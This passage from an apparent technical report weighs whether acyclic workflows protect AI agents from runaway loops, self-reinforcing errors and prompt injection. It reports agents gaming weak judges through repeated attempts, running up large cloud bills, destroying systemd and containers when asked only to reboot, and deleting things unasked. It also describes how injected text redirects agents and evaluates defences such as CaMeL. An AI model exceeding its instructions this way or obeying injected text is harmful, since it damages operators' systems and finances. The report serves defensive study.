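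0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%

Independent attempts can still exploit a weak judge by chance. If the model can't solve a particular problem at all, each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The risk is the same whether the ten attempts run one after another or side by side. Limiting the number of attempts or using a better judge reduces it, but making the workflow acyclic does not.

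Fixing the number of revisions doesn't protect against self-reinforcing errors either. The five rounds in the essay experiment can be unrolled into an acyclic chain of ten steps that alternate between judge and writer.

### How a pipeline passes errors on

A pipeline with a single draft and no revision avoids this kind of reward hacking, but an early mistake affects every later step that depends on it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples such as a missing filter in a database query or a wrong ID. Later steps treat the faulty result as correct, so the final output can be internally consistent but wrong. This happens in loops too, but an agent in a loop can return to the faulty step if it notices the problem.

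Fan-out spreads an early error to more steps. If one step picks the wrong customer record and passes it to 20 parallel workers, all 20 will work on the wrong customer. A majority vote among them would confirm the mistake, because voting corrects errors only when the voters don't all share them.

Agents often don't go back to earlier steps even when they can. Pakhomov and colleagues report that in 1,074 of 1,350 earlier runs, the agent declared its task finished. In 393 of those 1,074, a tool had confirmed saving a value that was wrong, and the error remained. The tool had saved what the agent asked it to save, so the confirmation was accurate but gave the agent no reason to recheck the value.

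Acyclic designs can limit how far errors spread by giving each step only the information it needs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a method that splits a task into a DAG of subgoals with separate contexts. A mistake on one subgoal still affects subgoals that use the result, but it can't influence unrelated ones. This isolation comes from the separate contexts rather than the absence of cycles, so a loop can do the same by giving subtasks to agents with fresh contexts.

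### What the 17-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind LLMCompiler) reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while central checking limits this to 4.4. The first figure doesn't mean that a team without feedback makes 17 times as many mistakes.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, all with the same total reasoning budget. In the independent team, three agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their results. In the centralized team, an orchestrator gives work to three agents, checks what they return and can send it back for up to five rounds. In the decentralized team, the agents debate each other, and the hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct communication between agents.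 The workflow between agents is acyclic in the independent team and loops in the centralized one, although every agent also runs its own loop.

The last column below is calculated from the success rates. It divides each team's failure rate by that of the single agent:

| System | Success | Reported error amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
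| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues define error amplification in their list of metrics as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The reported factors can't be that ratio, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time and no team can fail 17.2 times as often. According to the table that lists them, the factors are "trace-level" and come from an analysis of the tokens in the run records. They therefore describe something about the process, not how often the teams failed.

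The study also reports a third measure, the rate of factual errors in the output. Teams whose agents check one another's work reduced these errors by 22.7% on average, while the independent team made 4.6% more of them than a single agent. A centralized team can therefore have an amplification factor of 4.4 and still make fewer factual errors than a single agent.

The trace-level factor also did not help explain which systems succeeded. In a statistical model that included other measures of coordination, its main effect was small and not significant (p = 0.66). Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences in success better than the spread of errors does.

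The error rates suggest that checking helps. The rate of errors in which an agent left out information established earlier was 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. But the team with an orchestrator had both a checker and the ability to send work back, so we can't tell from this study which of these helped. The independent agents also worked in parallel, so the result is weak evidence about a chain in which each agent builds on the last one's output.

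Dividing the work among agents greatly reduced success when each step depended on the previous one. In PlanCraft, a crafting game where every action changes the inventory, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the centralized team 28.2% and the independent team 17.0%. The single agent's history contained all its earlier mistakes, but also everything else it needed to know. On questions about company finances, which divide more easily into separate parts, the centralized team scored 63.1% and the single agent 34.9%.

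The disadvantage of independent agents may also depend on the model. On a web research benchmark, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 35% as a team of independent agents, but Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better as a team (40%) than alone (36%).

### What forbidding cycles would change

Banning cycles reduces the self-reinforcement of errors mainly because of how people usually build acyclic workflows. These workflows tend to include one draft instead of ten, which gives a model little chance to adapt to a judge. They also often pass each step only the inputs it needs, which keeps old mistakes out of the context of later steps. An acyclic chain that includes many revisions and passes on the full transcript loses both advantages.

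A loop can have the same protections. The harness can limit the number of revisions, start new attempts with a clean context and an accurate description of the current state, and show the judge only the latest draft. Where possible, it can also replace the judge with a test of the actual result. For the failing test, the harness would discard the transcript of a failed patch, restore the original code and briefly tell the model what went wrong.

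Forbidding cycles doesn't stop an early error from spreading to later steps, and it removes the most direct way to repair one. A check after each step can at least stop the pipeline before it builds on a bad result.

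## Would a ban on cycles have stopped agents that ran away?

A runaway agent keeps acting, or acts on a much larger scale than anyone intended, and nothing stops it in time. It may repeat the same kind of call thousands of times, start many other agents, or take one oversized action, such as renting far more computing power than a job needs. A ban on cycles targets repetition, but it doesn't limit how many agents a workflow starts or how much a single step can spend.

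### Searching code for endless loops

The most systematic evidence on repetition comes from program code rather than from incidents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent's code, without running it, for "infinite agentic loops". These are paths that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit.

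A search for the word "while" would miss many of these loops because the agent frameworks create them. In AutoGen, for example, a single function call can start a conversation in which agents keep replying to each other. IAL-Scan therefore works in four stages:

1. It translates each project into a standard list of model calls, tool calls, loops, stored data and limits, using rules for eight frameworks.
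2. It builds a graph of how control passes between these, including arrows that exist only because of the framework, such as one agent handing over to another.
3. It finds the cycles in the graph and keeps those that a running agent can reach and that contain costly calls or a growing history. It drops routine cycles, such as code that reads a list page by page.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count. Neither does a turn limit on an inner agent if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.

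GPT-5.5 then reviews the remaining candidates and may discard them but not add any. Two of the researchers checked the rest by hand.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python projects, leaving out frameworks, tutorials and isolated examples. The code analysis found 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 68 endless loops in 47 projects. The other six alerts were real loops with limits that IAL-Scan had failed to recognize, such as a counter outside the loop. The confirmed loops fell into these classes:

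| Where the loop was | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Chats between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | 2 |
| Agent runners, delegation and evaluators | 5 | 4 |

The researchers confirmed a loop only if no strong limit covered it, so all 68 confirmed loops lacked an effective limit by definition. The figure therefore can't show how well limits prevent incidents.

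It is also unclear how many of these loops would ever run away. Hou and colleagues judged them from the code, and such a loop normally ends when the model gives a usable answer. They judged that 65 of the 68 could run up large bills for model calls. In 19 cases the history also grows with each pass, so a run might eventually crash when it no longer fits in the model's context.

### How many of the loops a ban would reach

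Checking the drawn workflow would probably have caught only a minority of the 68. Hou and colleagues classed nine as workflow loops. They also listed the causes of each loop, which can overlap, and 21 had a workflow cycle without a verified limit among their causes. Such a check could therefore have caught roughly 13% to 31%.

The rest were mostly in places that a workflow diagram doesn't show. Bisheng, an open-source project, has a function that sends requests to Moonshot's models. If the model's response contains a web search request, the function adds the request to the history and calls the model again, repeating this until a response contains no search request. To the rest of the program, the whole loop is one model call, so a developer could put it in a strict DAG and the DAG would pass the cycle check.

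A limit on the workflow can fail for the same reason. NVIDIA published a virtual assistant in which one function calls the model and checks whether the reply contains text or a tool call. If it contains neither, the function adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again, with no maximum number of retries. If a LangGraph step contained this function, LangGraph's step limit wouldn't stop the retries, because they would all happen within that step.

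A ban that covered all the code, including functions like these, would have prevented all 68 loops. It would also have ruled out the ordinary agent loop and every retry with a sensible limit. Adding a limit to each of the 68 loops would have made them finite without redesigning the agents.

### Why 47 projects is a minimum

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those in the study, and the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues ran two other detectors, both using GPT-5.5, on the 264 projects with candidates. One was the coding agent Codex, which examined whole projects, and the other read files one at a time. The researchers checked 239 places that only these detectors had flagged and found seven more endless loops.

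More loops may remain undetected even in those 264 projects, because the other detectors were not very sensitive. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops, and the file-by-file detector found 23. Codex also hit a time or error limit in 75 projects. Nobody ran this second check on the remaining 6,285 projects.

GPT-5.5's review also varied between runs. When Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan twice more with the same settings, it found 64 and then 60 of the 68 loops, so the review can miss real cases in a single run.

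The study did not cover other loops. IAL-Scan handles only Python and eight frameworks, and the researchers excluded runs that get nowhere for reasons not visible in the code. IAL-Scan also treats a framework's default limit, or one that depends on the user's settings, as effective, even though an agent could waste a lot of money before reaching either.

### Four incidents

Public accounts of runaway agents are often second-hand or come from a single user. The table judges whether each control would have stopped four of the better-described cases:

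| Incident | Acyclic rule | Spending cap | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent, about $50,000 | Yes, if it covered retries | Yes, if checked before each call | It could have protected the company's data, but not stopped the calls |
| Oversized cloud machines, $6,531 | At most, it would have prevented duplicates | Yes, if it covered cloud resources and took effect at once | Yes |
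| 572 background summaries | Probably not | Yes | Probably not, since the user had turned the feature on |
| 22 long-running agents, 2.34 billion tokens | Only if it covered each agent's own loop | Yes, if all the agents shared it | Only if new agents needed approval |

### The accounting agent

The most expensive of the four comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy. It became widely known through *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company involved is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the figures.

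*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a financial-services company that used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts and let it read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions.

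These figures imply more than four calls per second, at about $3.30 each. If the calls went to a language model, each would have been very large and taken some time, so a loop that waits for every reply could hardly have made them that fast. The calls may have multiplied across parallel branches as well as repeated in a loop.

A fixed pipeline would have called the formatting tool once and then stopped or passed the record to a person. A pipeline that allowed unlimited retries of the current step could have failed in the same way as the agent. A spending cap of $500, checked before each call, would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds at the reported rate. Calls already in progress might have added a little to the bill.

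Churchill also recommends narrower permissions. An agent that could only propose changes to the accounts could not have disrupted transactions, but it could still have made the 15,000 calls.

### Repetition outside the workflow

A workflow can be acyclic and still run far too often. In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes turning on a feature that writes summaries in the background. The feature produced 572 summaries between midnight and 11:40 a.m., an average of one every 73 seconds. Writing a summary may involve no cycle. The repetition came from whatever kept starting the job, much as Airflow can rerun the same DAG every day.

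An agent can also use up its budget while waiting. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines a mode of Codex that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn until it reaches a goal. While the agent waits for something, it keeps checking, and with each check the model rereads a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the firm's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used this mode consumed half of all input tokens. On average, each used about 72 times as many input tokens as a session without it.

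A ban on cycles would stop this kind of waiting, but so would a harness that paused the model until the result arrived, and the agent could then keep its loop.

### The oversized machines

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a network run by hobbyists, to scan it. The agent rented machines from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and left its operator with a bill of $6,531.30.

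Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, gives more detail but mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so its other details may also be wrong. According to Cross, the agent's plan called for five machines with 48 virtual processors each, although a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. When the deployment ran into errors, the agent repeated it several times, and each attempt created more machines. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

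The size of the bill supports the claim about duplicates. For five machines alone to cost $6,531 in the 24 hours that Cross reports, each would have to cost about $54 an hour, far more than a machine of that size normally does. Duplicates or other charges, such as network traffic, must have made up much of the total.

This incident therefore involved both an oversized action and repetition. An acyclic workflow with a single deployment step would have avoided the duplicates, but it would still have rented the five machines. It might even have left them on, because rented machines keep running, and costing money, after the workflow that started them ends.

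A cap on tokens or turns would not have included the cost of the machines. A permission check would have limited that cost more directly. The operator could have allowed the agent to rent only small machines, or required approval for any machine above a certain hourly price.

Neither a ban on cycles nor a turn limit prevents a destructive first action, and an agent can go far beyond its instructions with a single command. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint on Codex's GitHub page, lasertiger puts the damage at more than $10,000. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection of incidents, the security company Cyera says the clearest pattern is coding agents deleting things without being asked.

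### How an acyclic system can become huge

Suppose that an agent starts six others, each of those starts six more, and so on for five levels. According to *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* (2026), a third-party blog post, Codex's command-line version supports six subagents at a time. Claude Code, as mentioned earlier, allows five levels of nesting. The example combines limits from two products, and Codex's default depth of 1 would prevent it. Without such a restriction, the first agent sets off

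6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ = 9,330 agents

The workflow need not contain a cycle. A designer could give each level its own role and let agents start only agents at the level below, and the resulting graph would pass a check for cycles with Kahn's algorithm.

The number of levels matters most when each agent starts many others:

| Levels | Three started by each agent | Six started by each agent |
|---|---|---|
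| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 3 | 39 | 258 |
| 4 | 120 | 1,554 |
| 5 | 363 | 9,330 |

If each agent reads 100,000 tokens, the full tree reads about 933 million. At the prices in the same blog post, that would cost about $930 with Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, or $4,700 with Sol, the most expensive, excluding output.

A tree can also spend the money much faster than a loop. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes and then starts its six children. The whole tree finishes in an hour, while one agent doing the same work in sequence would need about 65 days. If only six agents could run at a time, the work would take at least 11 days. Limiting how many agents run at once therefore gives people more time to step in, but it doesn't reduce the total bill.

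The number of agents is a poor guide to how many tokens a run will use. A developer who writes as rulestack reports in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* that a single prompt led to a 23-hour run. Of the 3.57 billion tokens, 22 long-lived agents used 2.34 billion, or about 106 million each. Most of that use must have come from how long each agent worked, so a limit on the number of agents would have saved few tokens unless it was very low.

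The context each agent inherits matters too. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user compares two jobs on similar machines. One started 360 subagents, which inherited a long conversation from their parent, and the other started 352 in a new session. The first job used 2.6 times as much of the user's allowance.

### Spending caps that react too late

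A spending cap could in principle have stopped all four incidents, but some caps don't work as their users expect. In *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), a developer reports that their agent ran up a debt of $563.88 on an account with $5 of prepaid credit, and blames a delay in the billing system. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reports a monthly bill of $812.47 despite a configured limit of $600.

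Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports warnings that cloud billing also lags about a day behind what agents spend. The DN42 bill accumulated in about a day and the accounting agent's in under an hour, so a cap based on billing data could have taken effect too late in both cases.

A harness can enforce its own cap sooner because it tracks each model call as it happens. But it tracks only the calls that pass through it, so its cap doesn't cover the price of a machine the agent rents or a paid service that a script contacts directly. Stopping those costs requires a limit where the spending happens.

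### The limits in current frameworks

Most frameworks already offer some protection against runaway agents, but each limit counts only one thing:

| Limit | Examples | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns or iterations | LangChain, CrewAI, the Agent SDKs from OpenAI and Anthropic | Passes through an agent's loop | An outer loop that keeps restarting the agent |
| "Recursion" limit | LangGraph | Steps in one run of a graph | A loop inside a step |
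| Termination condition | AutoGen | Turns, or a closing message from an agent | A closing message that never comes |
| Nesting depth | Codex, Claude Code, OpenClaw | Levels of agents | Many agents on one level |
| Simultaneous agents | Codex, OpenClaw | Agents active at the same time | New agents that replace finished ones |

None of these limits would have blocked the first oversized machine on DN42.

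A ban on nested agents, like the one Claude Code had until June 2026, prevents the tree of 9,330 agents by allowing only one level of subagents. The main agent can still start subagents one after another, and the model may decide how many to start, within any limits the harness sets. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 has a strong sense of the right number, but adds that developers can influence it through instructions. An instruction is a weaker safeguard than a limit in code because it works only if the model follows it.

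Limits also fail when developers don't use them properly. Hou and colleagues found at least one project with an endless loop for each of the eight frameworks they covered, including those with built-in limits. Developers had left limits out, set them badly or put them in the wrong place. LangGraph and AutoGen accounted for 45 of the 68 loops, but the study doesn't report how many projects used each framework, so they may simply be the most popular.

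### Do these limits reduce incidents?

No study appears to have measured how often agents run away with and without such limits. Hou and colleagues counted loops that could run forever, but not how often any of them did. Cyera counted incidents by type of harm, including 30 in which agents disrupted services or physical systems. Runaway loops caused some of these, but calculating a rate would also require the number of agents in use.

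Cross cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which most companies using agents had at least one incident in the previous year. More than a third of those incidents led to direct financial losses. As Cross presents them, these survey figures also don't separate runaway agents from other failures, or companies with limits from those without.

The case for limits therefore rests on how they work. A cap of 50 turns stops an agent from taking a 51st if the harness counts every turn. How much harm this prevents depends on how often agents would otherwise continue and how much damage they can do in 50 turns. Claude Code's switch from no nesting to five levels could provide a rough comparison if Anthropic published how often agents ran away before and after it.

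## Does fixing the plan in advance protect an agent from hostile text?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent then follows them as if they came from its user.

The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model has no formal way to tell the two apart. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a budget file to the address in a project brief that an outsider can edit. In an agent loop, the text of the brief becomes part of the prompt the model uses to choose its next action. The text can therefore influence everything the agent does afterwards, including which other files it opens and whom it writes to.

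If the model lists its actions before it opens the brief, hostile text in the brief can't change the list. The plan-first designs described earlier saved time and model calls, but security researchers value them for this reason.

### Designs that fix the actions first

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

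The strictest design limits the model to a fixed list of actions that a developer has prepared. The model translates the user's request into one of these actions and never sees the results. A customer-service agent, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the user's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Hostile text in the order database can't redirect the model because the model never reads it. But the developer has to foresee every kind of request.

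Plan-then-execute fixes the tool calls for each request in advance, as ReWOO does, so tool results can only fill in the details of later calls. *IPIGuard* (2025) writes the plan as a DAG and restricts any new calls once execution begins.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, turns the user's request into a program. For the budget file, a simplified version would be:

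```
brief   = read_file("project brief")
address = extract(brief, "email address")
send_file("budget", to=address)
```

One model writes the program from the user's request, without access to the brief. A second model, which has no tools, reads the brief and extracts the address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

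### The address can still be wrong

This program sends one file, once, whatever the brief contains. But an outsider who changes the address in the brief will receive the budget, even though the agent followed its plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of plan-first agents, counts an injection as successful if it adds a call outside the plan or corrupts a value that the plan uses. A fixed plan prevents added calls, but it doesn't stop hostile text from corrupting those values.

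| Design | Can text in the brief add an action? | Can it change the address? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed list of actions | No | Yes, if a prepared action takes the address from the brief |
| Plan-then-execute | No | Yes |
| CaMeL | No | Yes, but a policy can block the call |

CaMeL's policy can block the call because the software records that the address came from the brief. That record doesn't show whether the address is genuine, so a rule against unfamiliar recipients also blocks legitimate ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test on banking tasks in which a strict list of approved payees lowered the share of tasks solved from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee.

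A safer approach is to take the address from a source that outsiders can't edit. *Trident* (2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice this way. The invoice can determine which of three known suppliers the agent pays, but the account number comes from the company's own records. Similarly, the brief could name the client and a company directory could supply the address. Hostile text might then select the wrong client, but only one already in the directory.

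### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for these defenses, has 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. The original version combines these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, tested three models with and without CaMeL. The first two columns show tasks solved when there was no attack:

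| Model | Tasks solved, no defense | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% | 26.5% | 32.3% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the two stronger models solved fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it. *Trident* reports a similar result for GPT-4.1. The share of tasks solved fell from 82.5% to 42.3%, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 34.1% to zero. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an agent with CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks and resisted all 629 attacks.

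These scores are far below the 77% of AgentDojo tasks on which CaMeL provides provable guarantees, according to Guerin and Guerin. The models and settings differ between studies. All three later tests also come from developers of competing defenses, who may not have achieved CaMeL's best performance.

CaMeL seems to lower task success less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no security policies, so these drops don't include any tasks that a policy would have blocked.

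AgentDojo is a poor measure of how much newer models benefit from fixing the plan in advance, because its standard attack often fails against them even without a defense. In *Trident*'s tests, the attack never succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5. CaMeL had no successful attacks to prevent, but it still reduced the share of tasks solved from 86.6% to 46.4%. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, every attack also failed against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL.

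This doesn't mean these models are safe. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AgentDyn* that many newer models were probably trained on the standard attack. *Trident* used different tasks and attacks, and 12.9% of the attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a large public competition in which some attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

### When the next step depends on what was read

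An agent can plan "pay the bill in this file" in advance, since it only has to read the file and send the money. It can't plan "take care of what the caterer's email asks for" in advance, because the email might call for a payment, a guest list or both. Sorting an inbox raises the same problem, as does buying something online if the shop unexpectedly requires a login. An agent that answers questions from a database may also need to see the first results before it can tell whether it needs another query.

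AgentDojo contains few such tasks. Li and colleagues count 6 of the 97, while *Trident* uses a different definition and counts 20. All 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark require the agent to change its plan along the way. Without a defense, GPT-4o solved 53.3% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.0%. With CaMeL, none of the three models solved any of the tasks.

The fixed plan is only part of the reason for CaMeL's low scores elsewhere. *Trident* reports that GPT-4.1 loses about 40 percentage points on AgentDojo with CaMeL, or 39 tasks. Only 20 tasks are data-dependent, so failing all of them would explain only about half of the loss.

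The same study recorded why CaMeL failed on ReplanInject, a benchmark in which untrusted content determines part of the plan in 43 of 45 tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, the security policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377 runs, the model that reads untrusted text failed to extract what the program needed.

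An experiment by Hempel and colleagues also suggests that strict rules about data reduce the number of tasks an agent solves, even without a fixed plan. They kept the ordinary agent loop but placed a monitor outside it. In its strictest setting, the monitor blocked any action that couldn't be justified under its policy, for example because an address came from an untrusted document. GPT-4.1 then solved 42.7% of AgentDojo tasks, close to the 38.0% it solved with CaMeL.

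Peters-Gill and colleagues found that with the security policies turned off, most of the remaining failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones. The program that called the agent had already been written, so it continued with the wrong data.

### Why acyclicity is not the source of the protection

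A prewritten plan can contain loops. For example, a program that notifies all of a user's regular collaborators about a vacation can loop over a list whose length was unknown when the program was written. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies prewritten plans to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and its planner writes a program with loops and branches before the run starts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a programming language that allows only bounded loops, to make such programs easier to check.

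Hostile text can affect which branch a program takes, but only among the branches the planner wrote. This is still dangerous if one of those branches can do harm when taken wrongly, such as one that deletes a file when a document is marked obsolete.

An acyclic workflow can also be vulnerable to hostile text. If a model reads an untrusted document and then chooses among several forward steps, the document can influence its choice. The growing DAGs of Guerin and Guerin have this weakness because a model reviews the results and may add steps. Their design therefore relies on a separate gate, written in ordinary code, that checks whether each tool call is within the agent's permissions.

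Hostile text can also reach an agent's plan through delegation. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied agents arranged in a tree, where a parent can call its children but children cannot call their parent. Even if every agent uses CaMeL, a parent may copy untrusted text into its instructions to a child, which then plans from those instructions as if they came from a trusted user. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent. All the attacks that still succeeded used this route, and none succeeded once the agents had separate channels for instructions and untrusted data.

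A fixed plan protects an agent by preventing untrusted data from influencing its choice of actions. An agent that loops can have the same protection if the loop uses only trusted data. For example, the agent with the failing test can edit and retest repeatedly without exposure to prompt injection, provided that no outsider can influence the code or the error messages. If it also reads a public bug report, that report can influence its next edit.

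Even a loop that returns very little information to the planner can weaken the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss the criticism that repeated failures in CaMeL's retry loop can leak information about data the planner isn't supposed to see. Their version doesn't retry failed programs.

### Loops with limited exposure

The system in *Trident* keeps a loop but limits what the planner can learn from untrusted text. The planner asks a second model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice. Software charges each answer to a budget β, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit, and a choice among k categories costs log₂ k. Reports of success or failure cost 1 bit each from a second budget, σ, if untrusted data could affect them. With everything else held fixed, including the user's decisions, an attacker can bring about at most

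2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions. If both budgets are zero, hostile text can't change the sequence at all. In practice the limit is loose. The median ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits of the first kind and 5 of the second, and 24 bits already allow about 17 million sequences. The security in the tests came from hiding the text, restricting permissions and asking the user, since the budgets were too large to have any effect.

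These are the results on ReplanInject when every run included an attack:

| Design | Tasks solved, GPT-4.1 | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Tasks solved, Sonnet 4.5 | Successful attacks, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, no defense | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

Trident's attack figures are based on a user who approves every permission request, and there was about one request per run. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Trident's developers created the benchmark, so other tests may be less favorable. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Trident solved 68.0% of tasks without an attack, but it cost about ten times as much per run as the undefended agent.

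Hempel and colleagues let the agent read untrusted text directly and restrict only its actions. Their monitor can hold an action while the agent continues. For example, a message goes out immediately if the user typed the recipient's address and the data isn't sensitive. If the address came from a document, a second model or a person decides whether to send the message. With a second model making these decisions, GPT-4.1 solved 85.1% of AgentDojo tasks, about as many as without a defense, and 2.7% of attacks succeeded.

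This design doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee, because hostile text can still influence the agent's choices and the second model may approve a harmful one. When attackers adapted their text to the defense, they succeeded in 8.8% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defense. The agent can still change its plan, and on AgentDyn, where CaMeL solved no tasks, GPT-4o with the monitor solved 51.7% when there was no attack. Under attack it solved 37.1%, fewer than the undefended agent's 55.5%, because some later steps depended on actions that the monitor was still holding.

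## Which designs keep the loop but guarantee that it ends?

A cap on turns makes any loop finite, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does before reaching the cap. Other designs add more structure and still let the agent go back. They differ in where they put the repetition:

- A nested design has an acyclic outer workflow with a capped loop inside each step.
- A versioned design has a fixed plan that a model may replace a set number of times.
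- A routed design is a graph with a few chosen back edges, usually for recovery after a failure.

For the failing test, an agent in a nested design might find the fault, write the patch and test it once each, with up to 20 model turns in each step. In a versioned design, the agent would write a new plan after a failed patch, perhaps twice at most. A routed design would have a single arrow from the failed test back to finding the fault, with a counter to limit how often the agent can follow it.

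*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a routed design for industrial equipment. If the planning software finds no valid plan, one agent analyzes the cause, another makes the approved changes, and control returns to planning. CloudWeGo's *Plan-Execute Agent* documents a prebuilt component with a planner, an executor and a replanner that adjusts the plan as results come in. Both kinds of back edge need a limit in ordinary code to guarantee that the loop ends.

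A good reason to allow at least one new plan is that models can become less accurate as they plan further ahead. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B was correct 74.3% of the time when it planned one step ahead, 60.7% for two steps and 44.7% for three.

### How Graph Harness works

Graph Harness, which Wei proposed in April 2026, is a versioned design. A planner, typically a language model, writes a DAG of steps. Each step has a timeout, a retry limit, a label for its side effects, and a contract that its output must satisfy. Software rejects the plan if it contains a cycle, a step that nothing leads to, or a step without a contract.

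Once a plan starts running, nothing may add, remove or reconnect its steps. Any such change requires a new plan with a new version number, so the log shows which plan each action belonged to.

Wei keeps planning, execution and recovery apart. The execution layer starts steps when they are ready and reports failures. The recovery layer chooses the response, in a fixed order:

1. Retry the step unchanged, which suits temporary errors such as a network timeout.
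2. Repair the step locally by changing its configuration, such as its login details, but not the graph.
3. Ask the planner for a new version of the plan.

The harness enforces this order by recording whether it has retried and repaired each step. It does not request a new plan until it has tried to repair every failed step. This prevents a model from rewriting its plan after every small error. But if the plan itself is wrong, the system wastes a retry and a repair before it can request a new one.

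The recovery layer also keeps past failures out of the running steps' context. That should reduce self-conditioning, but a plain retry then runs without information about why the last attempt failed.

### Why a plan must end

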